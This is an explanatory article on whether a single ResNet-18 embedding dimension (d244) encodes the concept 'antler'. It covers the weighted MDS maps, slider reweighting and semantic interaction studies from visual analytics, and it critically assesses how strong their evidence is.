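# Testing whether one dimension of a convolutional network encodes a human concept by reweighting and re-projecting image embeddings

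## What a dimension, an embedding and a concept are

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that classifies images. To do this, it first turns each image into a list of numbers, called the image's embedding. Each position in the list is a dimension. The embeddings of ResNet-18, a small and widely used network, have 512 dimensions, which the network learned by training on more than a million labelled photographs. Nobody decided what any dimension should stand for, so each is identified only by its position in the list.

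One way to find out what a dimension stands for is to make it count for more when a computer arranges images by similarity, and to watch which images move. Bian, Wenskovitch and North (2020), in *DeepVA*, did this with photographs of deer. Their test has three steps:

1. Take a map of the images on which all 512 dimensions count equally, and raise the weight of one of them, here the dimension labelled d244.
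2. Recompute the distances between the images with the new weight, and redraw the map so that distances on the page match them as closely as a flat picture allows.
3. Look at whether the deer with antlers have moved away from the deer without.

Bian and colleagues linked dimension d244 to the concept "antler" because, when they increased its weight and re-projected the image embeddings, the deer lined up by how much antler they had. That conclusion is natural and may be right, but how well the new projection supports it depends a good deal on what "linked" means.

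The test comes from visual analytics, a field that builds interactive displays to help people make sense of large datasets. Early tools of this kind let users reshape a map of their data with one slider per column. In 2011, Endert, Han and colleagues objected in *Observation-level Interaction with Statistical Models for Visual Analytics* that such sliders demand expertise in the underlying model. They proposed that users drag data points together or apart and let the computer find weights that fit. Endert (2012) developed this approach in *Semantic Interaction for Visual Analytics*, and it is still called semantic interaction. Virginia Tech's *Andromeda* offers both sliders and dragging, and Bian's team built DeepVA on its design, replacing a table's columns with network embeddings. In a table of US states, one of the datasets Endert's group used, a slider might control spending per pupil,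 and the user knows what that is. Lin, Faust and North (2024) remark in *ImageSI* that setting weights directly only works when the features are interpretable. In the antler test, however, the user moves a slider of unknown meaning and tries to infer its meaning from the map. Bian and colleagues present this as a "side benefit" of a system meant for sorting images. Work on steering such maps has since moved away from weights on single dimensions. Lin and colleagues retrain the network itself, while Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Semantic Steering of Embedding Projections*, shift whole embeddings towards a blend of the user's examples and a language model's description of them.

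### How an image becomes 512 numbers

The basic part of a convolutional network is the filter, a small grid of numbers. The network slides the filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the pixels match the filter's pattern. The sums form another grid, called a channel, which shows where in the image the filter responded and how strongly.

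ResNet-18, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and first applies 64 filters, each 7 pixels square. Later filters work on the resulting maps, called channels, instead of pixels. As *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, the network adds up a filter's results across all incoming channels, so a channel deep in the network mixes information from everything before it. The maps get coarser as their number grows, from 64 channels of 56 by 56 positions to 128 of 28 by 28, 256 of 14 by 14, and finally 512 of 7 by 7.

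Between these operations the network applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, part of the software package that Bian's team used, applies ReLU at the end of every block of layers, including the last. The final 512 channels therefore contain no negative numbers.

The last step is average pooling. For each of the 512 channels, the network averages the 49 responses in the 7-by-7 grid into one number. If d244 is the average of channel 244, it is zero when that channel responds nowhere in the picture and positive otherwise.

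Averaging discards the position of each response. *Network In Network* (2013), which introduced the technique, describes this as an advantage, because an object can shift within the frame without much effect on the result. Averaging also discards the difference between a strong response in one place and a weak response everywhere. A channel that responds at 9.8 in one position and zero in the other 48 has the same average, 0.2, as a channel that responds at 0.2 in all 49. This matters for antlers, because the same pair fills more positions in a close-up than in a distant shot.

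*Network In Network* describes networks that feed the averages directly into the step that computes category probabilities, so each channel corresponds to one category by design. ResNet-18 has another layer between the averages and that step. This layer uses all 512 averages to compute a score for each of 1,000 categories, so the design doesn't assign any channel to a category or to a part of an animal. If d244 does stand for antlers, that association arose during training.

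Bian and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained to classify photographs, removed its final layer, and used the remaining network's output as the embedding. They write that they compressed the network's representations to 512 numbers with the package's own transformations. This probably means average pooling, which yields exactly 512 numbers, in which case d244 is the average of a single channel. If the compression instead mixed the channels, d244 would reflect the preprocessing as much as the network.

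### Dimensions, weights and directions

The word "weight" has two meanings in this area, and confusing them makes the test look stronger than it is. In neural network research, weights are the trained numbers that make up a network's filters and connect one layer to the next. PyTorch lists 11,689,512 trained numbers for ResNet-18. Of these, 512,000 are in the final layer, which has 1,000 for each dimension, one per category.

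The weight in the antler test is a factor that sets how much a difference in one dimension adds to the distance between two images. Each of the 512 dimensions has its own weight. All the weights start at 1, and the user can change them with a slider. They are outside the network, so raising the weight of d244 changes the map but not any image's value for d244 or the network's classifications. From here on, "weight" means this factor, and "network weights" means the trained numbers.

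A direction is a weighted combination of dimensions. To measure an image along a direction, one multiplies each of its 512 numbers x₁, x₂, …, x₅₁₂ by a coefficient and adds up the results:

u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + u₅₁₂x₅₁₂

A single dimension is the special case in which one coefficient is 1 and the others are 0. If the coefficients are 0.6 for d10, 0.8 for d391 and 0 for the rest, the sum measures a direction that lies along no single dimension. There are only 512 dimensions but infinitely many directions, so "the network represents antlers somewhere in its embedding" is a much safer statement than "the network represents antlers in d244", which is true only if the direction for antlers lies along that particular axis.

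There is some reason to think that the axes are not an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If they were, a human concept would be very unlikely to line up with one of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that an operation like ReLU acts on each axis separately, which sets the axes apart from other directions. ResNet-18 applies ReLU to each channel before averaging it. Whether this is enough to align a human concept with one axis has to be tested, and many dimensions turn out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

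### What counts as a concept

Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify in different contexts. Such a concept may have no human name, and people may not even be able to describe it. The reweighting test requires a narrower definition because its last step involves a person looking at a map. Here, a concept is a property that people can judge to be present or absent in an image, or present to some degree, such as "has antlers", "is a deer" or "has its mouth open".

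The network produces the number d244, and people judge from pictures whether the concept "has antlers" applies. The test measures how well the number agrees with those judgements, so its result can be no more precise than the judgements are.

It is usually clear whether a photograph shows antlers, but not always. A young buck may have only short stubs, and a stag's head may be outside the frame. The photographs in the deer test came from STL-10, a public collection of images only 96 pixels on a side, and at that size a thin antler in front of a bare tree can be hard to make out. Bian and colleagues chose the concept partly because antlers are shaped like the trees behind them and count only when attached to a deer's head. Two careful people could label some of these images differently, and if there are many such images, the labels affect how clean the separation looks. It is safer to settle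 the labels before anyone looks at d244.

The concept can also be a matter of degree. The antler images were divided into 50 with antlers and 50 without, which treats the concept as a yes-or-no property, but the redrawn map was interpreted as ordering the deer by how much antler they had. "How much" could mean the size of the antlers or the share of the picture they fill. Small antlers photographed up close can fill more of the picture than large antlers far away. A dimension could track either quantity and still put most antlered deer on the same side of the map.

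### Four meanings of "encodes"

People who say that a dimension encodes a concept may have any of four claims in mind. For d244 and antlers they are, from weakest to strongest:

1. Separation: among the images on the map, those with antlers differ in d244 from those without.
2. Detection: d244 is high when an image shows antlers and low when it does not, across a wide range of images that nobody picked for the purpose.
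3. Sole carriage: d244 carries the concept alone, in the sense that no other dimension, and no combination of dimensions, tracks antlers clearly better.
4. Use: the network uses d244 for antlers, so that changing its value inside the network changes the output in ways that have to do with antlers.

A dimension can separate deer with antlers from deer without them in a particular set of photographs for reasons unrelated to antlers. If the antlered deer in the set mostly stood in woodland and the others mostly in open fields, a dimension that responded to tree trunks would separate them very well.

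Detection rules that out, because a wide enough range of images will include antlers without trees and trees without antlers. It requires high values when the concept is present and low values when it is absent. Barez and colleagues give the example of a unit in a language model that one could fairly call a unit for "blue" because its value is large whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. The low values are harder to check because they must hold for every image without the concept. If d244 were equally high for antlers and bicycle wheels, it would pass a test on deer images but would not meet the requirement for low values.

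Even if d244 detects antlers well, another dimension might detect them just as well, or a combination of forty dimensions might detect them far better. In either case, d244 would be one of several contributors, and it would be misleading to say that the concept is located in that dimension.

A claim about use is different because it concerns what the network does with the number. An embedding can contain information that has no effect on the output. In ResNet-18 only one layer comes after the embedding, so d244 can affect the output only through its 1,000 network weights in that layer. Bian and colleagues had removed that layer, so there was no output for d244 to affect. The "blue" example in Barez's survey also requires that manipulating the unit push the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts.

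The claims are ordered by how much evidence each needs, but they do not nest perfectly. For example, a network could use d244 and a dozen other dimensions for antlers, in which case it would be true that the network uses d244 for antlers but false that d244 alone carries the concept.

Writers easily slip between these meanings, as Bian and colleagues do. They call d244 "related to" the concept of antlers, which requires little more than separation. They also conclude that "large values of d244 imply the presence of antlers", which is a claim about detection, and write that concepts such as this one can be "directly mapped to one feature", which sounds like a claim that the feature alone carries the concept. Their map bears directly on separation. The later sections examine how far the evidence supports the stronger claims.

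## How changing one weight changes the map of images

The way the computer turns weights into positions on the map partly determines how much a visible separation reveals about d244. DeepVA does this the same way as its predecessor, Andromeda. The 2016 dissertation *Designing and Evaluating Object-Level Interaction to Support Human-Model Communication in Data Analysis* presents Andromeda as a tool for people who are not experts in statistics. They can use it without seeing the arithmetic, but they need to understand the arithmetic to judge how strong the map's evidence is.

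### From weights to a map

The computer first works out a distance between every two images. For images i and j, Bian and colleagues use

D_w(i, j) = √( Σₖ wₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)² )

where xᵢₖ is the value of image i on dimension k, wₖ is the weight of that dimension, and Σₖ stands for adding up over all 512 dimensions. In words, one takes the difference between the two images on each dimension, squares it, multiplies it by the weight, adds up the 512 results and takes the square root. When every weight is 1, this is ordinary straight-line distance.

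A flat page can rarely reproduce all of these distances. Three images that are all 10 units apart form a triangle, but there is no place on the page for a fourth image that is also 10 units from each of them. Weighted multidimensional scaling (WMDS) therefore looks for the best compromise. It gives each image a position y on the page and chooses the positions that make the following sum, called the stress, as small as possible:

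stress = Σ over all pairs of ( distance on the page between yᵢ and yⱼ − D_w(i, j) )²

If two images are 32 units apart in the embedding and 30 units apart on the page, that pair adds 4 to the stress. A hundred images form 4,950 pairs, and WMDS has only 200 coordinates to fit them with, so some pairs end up too close together or too far apart.

The usual algorithm starts from an initial layout and shifts the points step by step until no small shift lowers the stress. Damrich and Kobak (2026), in *Stochastic non-metric MDS for noisy high-dimensional data*, point out that many layouts meet this condition, so the final map depends on the starting positions. Two runs with identical weights can put the same deer in different places. Anyone comparing maps before and after a weight change should therefore start the second run from the positions in the first, or check that the change in the map is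 larger than the difference between two runs at the same weight.

Raw stress does not reliably show whether the new map is better or worse than the old one, because raising a weight makes the distances longer, and longer distances produce larger errors even when the fit is just as good. *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of stress that avoids this problem. It rescales the map to its best-fitting size, then divides the stress by the sum of the squared distances in the embedding.

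### From a map back to weights

Inverse WMDS uses the same formula for stress but treats the positions as given and the weights as unknown. The user drags a few images to new places, and the computer looks for the weights that make the distances between embeddings best match the distances the user has set. It then redraws the whole map with those weights.

*andromeda js* (2022), a version of Andromeda that runs in a web browser, uses a simple search. It starts from equal weights and changes one weight at a time by a random amount. After each change, it rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1, and keeps the change if the stress has fallen. It goes through the whole list of dimensions 500 times.

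In DeepVA, dragging images raises the weights of a few dimensions, and the user can then move each one's slider to see what it does by itself. These dimensions are only candidates for the concept the user had in mind. Dragging six images sets 15 distances between them, but there are 512 weights to adjust, so many quite different sets of weights will fit those distances about equally well. A dimension can therefore gain weight without being the best match for the concept, and a better match can be left out.

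Users also often fail to tell the algorithm what they mean. Wang, Wenskovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging cognitive gaps between user and model in interactive dimension reduction*, studied this with 69 students in a data science course, who explored a table of 49 animals and 85 attributes in Andromeda. The algorithm considers only the points the user has moved or selected. Someone who drags the zebra away from the giraffe and towards the rabbit has to select the giraffe and the rabbit too, and many people don't realise this. When asked to make three clusters of two animals each, 54.5% of the students using the original version selected the right points, compared with 80.5% of those using a version that greyed out the ignored points and drew lines between the others.

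The algorithm also considers only relative distances. If a user pulls three animals together and touches nothing else, it may treat this as little more than a smaller version of the same arrangement. The original Andromeda also required at least three points, because two points give only one distance and nothing to compare it with. Wang and colleagues dealt with both problems by having the computer add three random untouched points for comparison. This helped on average, but the results for the same moved points varied a lot with the random choice, which is another reason to treat a weight found by dragging as a suggestion to follow up.

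### How much one weight in 512 matters

Moving a single slider avoids these difficulties because the user knows which weight has changed. The next question is how large the change must be to have a visible effect.

The answer is simplest if the dimensions are standardised, which means subtracting each dimension's average over the images on the map and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. Bian and colleagues write that they use "normalized" features, and this is probably what they mean. Every standardised dimension has a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation), and two images picked at random differ on it by an average squared amount of 2. A dimension with weight w therefore contributes 2w to the expected squared distance, while the other 511 dimensions, at weight 1, contribute 1,022 between them. The share of the one dimension is

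2w / (1,022 + 2w) = w / (511 + w)

The same slider position has a different effect in other versions of the method. *Explainable interactive projections of images* (Han, Faust and colleagues, 2023) also takes 512 averages from ResNet-18, but multiplies the data by the weights before computing distances. The distance calculation then squares the weight along with the difference, so the share becomes w² / (511 + w²).

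| Weight of one dimension, with the others at 1 | Share of expected squared distance if the weight multiplies the squared difference | Share if the weight multiplies the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 16% |
| 100 | 16% | 95% |
| 511 | 50% | 99.8% |

A tenfold weight has a barely noticeable effect in DeepVA's version but a substantial one in Han and colleagues' version. Han and colleagues also rescale the weights found by inverse WMDS to add up to 1, so the numbers look much smaller, with equal weights at about 0.002 each. This doesn't change the pattern on the map, because multiplying all the weights by the same number only enlarges or shrinks it. Comparing results from the two systems requires knowing the ratio of the raised weight to the others and whether the weight is applied before or after squaring.

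Suppose that two pairs of images both have the average squared difference of 1,022 on the other dimensions. The images in the first pair have the same value of d244, and those in the second differ by 2 standard deviations. With all weights at 1, the distances are 31.97 and 32.03, a difference too small to see on a screen. In DeepVA's version, a weight of 100 leaves the first distance unchanged and increases the second to 37.7, which is 18% longer than the first. A weight of 511 makes it 73% longer.

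Lowering the weight of d244 to zero instead shrinks the second distance from 32.03 to 31.97, so the map will look the same as before, even if d244 is a perfect detector of antlers. An unchanged map after lowering one weight or raising it slightly is therefore almost no evidence that the dimension is irrelevant. The test might reveal an effect only if the weight is raised a lot.

These shares depend on standardising the dimensions. Han and colleagues describe their first map as relying on the "raw image features". If they did not standardise those features, equal weights did not give equal shares. A dimension with ten times the standard deviation of another would have contributed a hundred times as much to the squared distances before anyone changed a weight.

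### When the dimension takes over the map

Classical scaling, an older relative of WMDS, gives an approximate value for the weight at which the images visibly line up by d244. A share of the squared distance doesn't give this weight directly because it is an average over all pairs.

For straight-line distances, classical scaling produces the same map as principal component analysis (PCA). The survey *Linear Dimensionality Reduction* (2014) explains that both maximise the spread of the points on the map. The first axis is the direction in which the images vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first.

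Multiplying the squared differences on d244 by w is the same as stretching that dimension by √w, which raises its variance from 1 to w. The variances of the other 511 dimensions add up to 511, but this total is not spread evenly over all directions, because many dimensions rise and fall together. For example, if deer and birds differ on a hundred dimensions, the direction that separates them will have a very large variance. To become the main axis of the map, d244 needs a variance larger than that of any direction in the other 511 dimensions.

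If the strongest direction holds 10% of the total variance, its variance is about 51, so d244 determines the main axis of the map once its weight passes about 51. By the formula above, d244 then supplies only 9% of the expected squared distance between images, so a dimension can determine the main axis while contributing little to the distances. If the second-strongest direction holds 5%, d244 appears on the second axis at a weight of about 26. In Han's version, which squares the weight, a weight of just over 7 is enough for the main axis.

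The threshold cannot be very low for any set of 100 images. The images can vary in at most 99 independent directions, so 511 units of variance average at least about 5.2 per direction, and the strongest direction must have at least that much.

All of this assumes that d244 is uncorrelated with the other dimensions. In practice it will be correlated with some of them, so the main axis turns gradually towards d244 as the weight rises instead of switching suddenly. At intermediate weights, the map sorts the images by a mixture of dimensions.

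WMDS also differs from classical scaling in a way that probably raises the threshold. When images differ on many unrelated dimensions, all the distances between them become nearly equal. Damrich and Kobak show that the best map for equal distances is a round disk with most of the points near its edge, whatever the images are. They simulated 99 points in three well-separated groups and added more and more dimensions of noise. Stress-based maps, the kind WMDS draws, stopped showing the groups at far fewer noise dimensions than PCA did. The number of noise dimensions needed to hide the groups in these maps grew with roughly the square of the distance between the groups, while theory suggests the fourth power for PCA.

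In a simulation by Damrich and Kobak, stress-based maps became badly distorted when the distances due to noise were about as long as those between the groups. If one dimension split the images into equal halves 2 standard deviations apart, and the other 511 dimensions were pure noise, these distances would be equal when the first dimension had a weight of about 256, five times the estimate of 51. This is probably too pessimistic for ResNet-18, whose dimensions are far from pure noise. Damrich and Kobak also used random starting positions in that simulation, whereas in practice they start from the classical map. Still, it is safer to expect the map to change at a weight somewhere between several dozen and a few hundred than at exactly 51.

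### All the weight on one dimension

As the weight of d244 increases, the other dimensions contribute less to the distance between two images. When all the weight is on d244, that distance is the difference between the images' d244 values.

If four images have the values 0, 1, 4 and 5 on d244, the six distances between them are 1, 4, 5, 3, 4 and 1. Placing the images at 0, 1, 4 and 5 centimetres along a ruler reproduces every distance exactly, so the stress is zero. The map is a straight line of images sorted by d244, with the spacing preserved. A histogram of the values holds the same information and is easier to read when many images have similar values and would overlap on the line.

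The line would appear for any dimension, even one that responded to nothing anyone could name. So when Bian and colleagues report that raising d244 arranged the deer linearly by antler, the linear arrangement is a product of the method. Only the order of the deer along the line and the gaps between them could reflect antlers. In the example, a wide gap separates two pairs of deer, which would fit a concept that is either present or absent. Evenly spaced values would better fit a concept that varies by degree.

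At weights below the limit, the other 511 dimensions spread the images sideways, and the line becomes a long cloud. This spread can be useful because it separates images with the same value of d244, but it also means that a cluster in the cloud may have nothing to do with d244.

### Dimensions that hardly vary

Standardising gives every dimension the same total influence at the start, including dimensions that are nearly constant. This can produce some odd maps.

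Suppose that a channel responds weakly in only two of 100 images, with an average of 0.1 for those two and 0 for the other 98. After division by the standard deviation, which is 0.014, the two images lie about 7 standard deviations from the rest. The average squared difference between images is still about 2, as on any other dimension, but all of it comes from the 196 pairs that include exactly one of the two images. When the user raises the weight, those two images move far to one side and the other 98 stay together.

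On the map this looks like a strong separation, even though the channel barely responded to anything. If both images happen to show a deer with its head turned, a user could wrongly conclude that the dimension encodes turned heads. The *andromeda js* code divides by the standard deviation however small it is, so the user sees no warning that a slider controls a dimension that barely varies. It helps to check the values before standardising and to leave out dimensions that hardly vary or that vary because of only a few images.

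Standardising also makes the effect of a weight depend on which images are on the map. If someone adds 50 pictures of cars to the 100 deer, the average and standard deviation of d244 change, and so does the effect of a weight of 100. A weight that separates the images well in one collection may therefore not work as well in another.

### How people read the maps

The axes of a WMDS map don't stand for named quantities such as height or income, as they do on an ordinary scatter plot. As Smelser and colleagues note, rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole map doesn't change the stress, so its orientation is arbitrary. The antlered deer may be on the right after one run and at the bottom after the next. Unless one dimension has most of the weight, the horizontal and vertical directions each combine many dimensions.

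Wang and colleagues found that users of Andromeda nevertheless often tried to match the map's horizontal and vertical directions to particular columns of the table. Even users who had raised the weight of the column they cared about did not know in which direction its values increased across the map. To find the animal with the highest value, they moved the cursor over the points at the edge one by one and read the numbers, which was slow and sometimes led them to miss the right animal.

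Sliders may encourage people to think about one variable at a time. Taylor, Kodali and colleagues, in *Evaluating Differences in Insights from Interactive Dimensionality Reduction Visualizations*, gave different versions of Andromeda to 152 statistics students and asked them to write down what they had learned about the animals. The 42 students who had sliders but could not drag points tended to name more variables and use words such as "weight", "increase" and "one". The 40 who could drag points but had no sliders tended to name more animals and use words such as "similar" and "far". Each version was used by a different class on a different day, so differences between the classes may explain some of the result.

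Wang's team tried to reduce the confusion about axes by resizing the points. When the user moves the cursor over a dimension's slider, each point grows or shrinks in proportion to its value on that dimension, so the user can immediately see where the high values are and in which direction they increase. In a pilot study, four of eight students had this feature. Those four quickly found the highest values, while one of the others overlooked a point and gave a wrong answer. In later interviews, all eight used both versions and agreed that the feature made it easier to find extremes and to describe how two attributes were related. One complained that the overall distribution was hard to see where many points overlapped.

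None of the eight participants thought the feature had helped them understand what the axes meant. Wang and colleagues say they do not wish to overstate its value, and with four people in each group, the study can't show much more than that the idea is worthwhile. Taylor and colleagues describe the current web version of Andromeda, which includes the feature.

In the antler test, sizing the points works on the original map, where all the weights are equal, an advantage that Wang's team did not study. One can see whether the deer with large points have antlers and those with small points do not, without reweighting anything. One can also see whether the large points are already close together, in which case other dimensions probably separate those deer too.

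## What the experiments with reweighted image features found

Bian and colleagues built DeepVA to test whether sorting images by dragging them is easier with features learned by a neural network than with older, hand-designed ones. They expected the advantage to be greatest for abstract concepts. They collected much less evidence on what a single dimension means.

### Nine trials

The experiments used three sorting tasks, each with 100 photographs from STL-10. The ground task had 50 pictures of green ground and 50 of blue sky or sea. The deer task had 50 deer and 50 birds, and the antler task had 50 deer with antlers and 50 without. The researchers chose birds because both birds and deer often appear in front of trees, which makes it harder to sort the pictures by background alone. They wanted to avoid the known problem of a classifier learning to recognise snow instead of wolves. They describe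 no such precaution for the antler task.

They tried each task with three kinds of features, and every kind gave 512 numbers per image:

- A colour histogram records how many pixels have each level of red, green and blue.
- SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, describes small local patterns. Here each number stood for one type of pattern.
- The network features were ResNet-18's embeddings.

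In each of the nine trials, they dragged some images to positions that expressed the concept, let the computer find new weights, and checked whether the other images moved to positions that fit the concept too. If not, they dragged more images. They stopped when the map matched the concept or when they gave up.

| Task | Colour histogram | SIFT | Network features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Completed | Mostly completed, with over 30 interactions | Completed |
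| Deer | Not completed | Mostly completed, with over 30 interactions | Completed |
| Antler | Not completed | Not completed | Completed |

An interaction here means moving one image or one slider. Every task took the fewest interactions with network features, and even the antler task took fewer with them than the two easier tasks took with either of the other kinds of features. Han and colleagues later tried colour histograms and SIFT in their own system and also got the most meaningful maps from network features. So the main result of DeepVA, that network features are better for this kind of sorting, seems solid enough, though it concerns all 512 dimensions together.

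### From six dragged images to one dimension

Bian and colleagues describe only the deer task step by step. With all weights equal, the map already showed a clear boundary between deer and birds. The researchers dragged three deer to the top right and three other pictures far away from them, then updated the map. The updated map had two clusters, and at least three dimensions (d10, d391 and d511) had gained weight.

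They then raised and lowered the weight of each of the three dimensions and found that d10 could separate the deer from the other images, so they set its weight to the maximum. They concluded from the resulting map that d10 has a linear relationship with the concept "deer".

This result is less impressive than it sounds. Bian and colleagues took the boundary on the first map as a sign that many features together distinguish deer from birds. If many dimensions differ between the two groups, it is not very surprising that one of the three with the most weight does too.

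The SIFT trial supports Bian and colleagues' case better. They also tested whether any of the SIFT features that had gained weight could be associated with deer, and found that several features together helped to group the deer but no single one did. So moving one slider doesn't separate images convincingly with every set of features. Pictures of birds in trees kept ending up among the deer, which Bian and colleagues attributed to branches and antlers having similar local shapes.

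For the other two tasks, they report the outcome but not the steps. They linked "ground" to d184 and "antler" to d244. They gave d244 the maximum weight, as they had done with d10. They printed the resulting map, along with pictures of the nine deer with the highest d244 values and the nine with the lowest. From the deer pictures, they concluded that large values imply antlers.

Eighteen pictures can't support that conclusion by themselves. Suppose that, of the 100 deer in the task, the nine highest all have antlers and the nine lowest have none. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen deer with antlers has a higher value than a randomly chosen deer without them, and 50% is chance. It would be 66% if d244 ordered the other 82 deer at random and 100% if it ordered them perfectly. The top and bottom rows would look equally convincing in both cases.

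### What DeepVA left unmeasured

The map of d244 shows the deer in between, but Bian and colleagues give no AUC or other separation score for d244, d10 or d184. They also don't say how many deer were out of place on the line. Readers have to judge the separation from small, partly overlapping photographs.

The experiments also had no held-out images, set aside until after the dimension was chosen. The deer photographs used to find d244 seem to be the same ones used to show that it works. It would have been easy to choose the dimension with half of the photographs and test it on the other half. Without this step, some of the apparent match may be luck, since there were 512 dimensions to choose from.

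Finally, only the system's designers took part, and they knew which concept they were looking for when they dragged the images and decided when the map was good enough. Someone hoping to see a pattern may excuse exceptions when judging whether the deer line up by antler. This bias matters less for colour histograms, which failed so badly that almost anyone would have given up. The designers could have asked someone who didn't know the concept what the deer at one end of the d244 map had in common.

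Each of the three concepts seemed to match a single dimension, and Bian and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the network features worked for the simpler concepts as well as the most complex one. They suggest that training on ImageNet, a large set of photographs labelled with many categories, teaches a network concepts at every level. But they picked the three concepts themselves and don't report looking for any others, so their three successes support this idea less than they would if the concepts had been a random sample.

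### Learning all the weights at once

Han and colleagues used the same network and the same dragging, let inverse WMDS set all 512 weights, and asked whether the new map matched the user's intention. They did not look for the meaning of any single dimension, and in their view, raising a feature's weight gives people no insight into what the feature means.

The first examples were 60 photographs of edamame pods from the researchers' colleagues in plant science, 20 each of diseased pods, pods ready to harvest and pods late to harvest. After the user dragged a few photographs of each kind apart, the new map had three main clusters that matched these categories. The user then sorted the same pods by number of seeds. This time the pods formed a line from one seed to three instead of separate groups, and two pods with three seeds ended up near those with two.

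Han and colleagues also used a small set of animal pictures, five or six each of horses, geese, sharks, snakes and eagles. Some of the horse pictures included people. When the user dragged these away from the pictures of horses alone, the images with people gathered at the top of the new map. In another trial, the user separated open-mouthed from close-mouthed animals by dragging six pictures, one of each kind for snakes, sharks and eagles. The open-mouthed animals then grouped together, including two sharks that the user had not moved. They took this as a sign that the map reflected the intended concept, but two sharks are a small sample.

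They measured success properly in a separate simulation, using a score that later work has adopted. For each image, let a be its average distance on the map to the other images in its class, and b its average distance to the images in the nearest other class. The image's silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of the map is the average over all images. It is near 0 when the classes overlap and near 1 when they form tight, distant clusters. Han and colleagues did not want clusters that tight, because the spread within a class can be informative. They aimed for maps on which images are about twice as far from the nearest other class as from their own, which gives a silhouette score of 0.5. They then doubled the score so that the ideal became 1. This adjusted silhouette score runs from −2 to 2, and a value above 1 means that the classes are more tightly clustered than they wanted.

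Bian and colleagues could have scored their antler map this way. The score would be about 1.2 if the 100 deer were evenly spaced along a line with all the antlered ones at one end, and about 0 if their order had nothing to do with antlers.

The simulation used 300 animal pictures, 60 for each of the five kinds. A program stood in for the user by picking a few images of each kind at random and specifying how far apart they should be. In one example with five images per kind, the resulting map of all 300 had an adjusted score of 0.91, close to the ideal. Moving more than about five to ten images per kind brought little improvement.

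This is good evidence that reweighting can sort animals by kind, but the evidence doesn't carry over to mouths or seeds. A network trained to classify photographs is likely to learn features that distinguish horses from sharks. The simulated user also had an unfair advantage over a real one, because it specified a distance of 0 between images of the same kind and √2 between images of different kinds. A real user can place at most three groups at equal distances from one another on a flat screen, so with five groups their instructions would have been less consistent.

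### Where reweighting fell short

Lin and colleagues tested reweighting on harder concepts and compared it with retraining. Their system, ImageSI, also starts from ResNet-18 and images the user has dragged, but it changes the network's weights instead of the distance formula. One version trains the network until the distances between embeddings match those the user set. The other pulls together the embeddings of images the user placed near each other and pushes apart those the user placed far apart.

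The idea came from text analysis, where *DeepSI* (Bian and North, 2021) had found that retraining a language network captured what users meant more accurately and with fewer interactions. *DeepVA* had already said that its system needed interactive retraining for images unlike those in the network's training data.

The main test was to sort images of sharks and snakes by whether their mouths were open. With reweighting, the map still mostly separated the images by species, with most sharks in the top half and most snakes in the bottom half. The sharks were partly sorted by mouth, but the snakes were in no useful order. In a simulation with 40 images, reweighting struggled to exceed an adjusted silhouette score of about 0.3, however many images the simulated user moved. A score of 0.3 means that images are only about 18% farther from the other class than from their own.

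Lin and colleagues give scores for four tasks in a longer account of the work. The table shows these scores for reweighting and for the two versions of retraining described above.

| Task | Reweighting, one map arranged by hand | Retraining, one map arranged by hand | Reweighting, best average in simulation | Retraining, best average in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open or closed mouth | 0.46 | 0.65–0.68 | about 0.3 | 0.54–0.60 |
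| One horse, several horses, or horse with person | 0.30 | 0.67–0.89 | 0.25 | 0.50–0.61 |
| Maturity of edamame pods | 0.57 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Number of seeds per pod | 0.32 | 0.55–0.84 | 0.11 | 0.47–0.55 |

Retraining did better than reweighting on every task. However, the scores for maps arranged by hand make both methods look better than they are. In the mouth example, the user had placed 16 of the 20 animals before the system drew the new map, so the score mostly reflects how well each method reproduced an arrangement it had already been given. The simulations are a better guide because they averaged ten runs on larger sets of images. In the simulations for mouths, reweighting scored about 0.3 and retraining scored up to 0.6.

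These results also make the earlier successes look weaker. Han and colleagues had judged by eye that reweighting captured both open mouths and seed numbers. When Lin's team scored the same two concepts on similar pictures, mouths scored poorly and seeds barely above zero. The image sets differed, so the findings don't directly contradict each other, but they do suggest that a person looking at a map of a few dozen images, some of which they have just arranged, can easily see more order than scoring would show. DeepVA's antler map was also judged by eye.

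ResNet-18 may have no dimension that encodes "mouth open". Inverse WMDS can put all the weight on one dimension, so if a single dimension separated the mouths well, the search should have had a good chance of finding it. But with so few images, it could still have missed it.

The embedding could also contain the concept along a direction that no set of weights can isolate. Suppose the difference between two dimensions tracks how open a mouth is, but neither dimension tracks it alone. Weights can stretch or shrink each dimension, but they can't subtract one from the other.

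The success of retraining shows that ResNet-18 can learn from a few examples to separate the mouths, but not whether the features that do this were already there or the training created them. Reweighting has the advantage of leaving the network unchanged, which is necessary for finding out what d244 stood for in the original. Lin and colleagues also point out a practical advantage, that a user can switch from one way of sorting to another without resetting the model, whereas contradictory instructions may confuse a network that keeps learning.

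### Can a slider work if nobody knows what it does?

Lin and colleagues left sliders out of their tool because they think setting weights directly works only with interpretable features. They did not understand ResNet's features well enough to tell users what each slider would do, and they expected 512 unexplained sliders to burden users more than help them.

Bian and colleagues wanted something different from a slider when they tested d244. Lin's users want a particular map, such as one sorted by mouth, and unlabelled sliders are of no use to them because they can't tell which one to move. In the antler test, Bian and colleagues moved the slider to find out what it does. They share Lin's view about making a particular map. They write that dragging images is more appropriate than direct manipulation for features that are hard to understand, and they recommend the sliders mainly for testing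 hypotheses about a feature.

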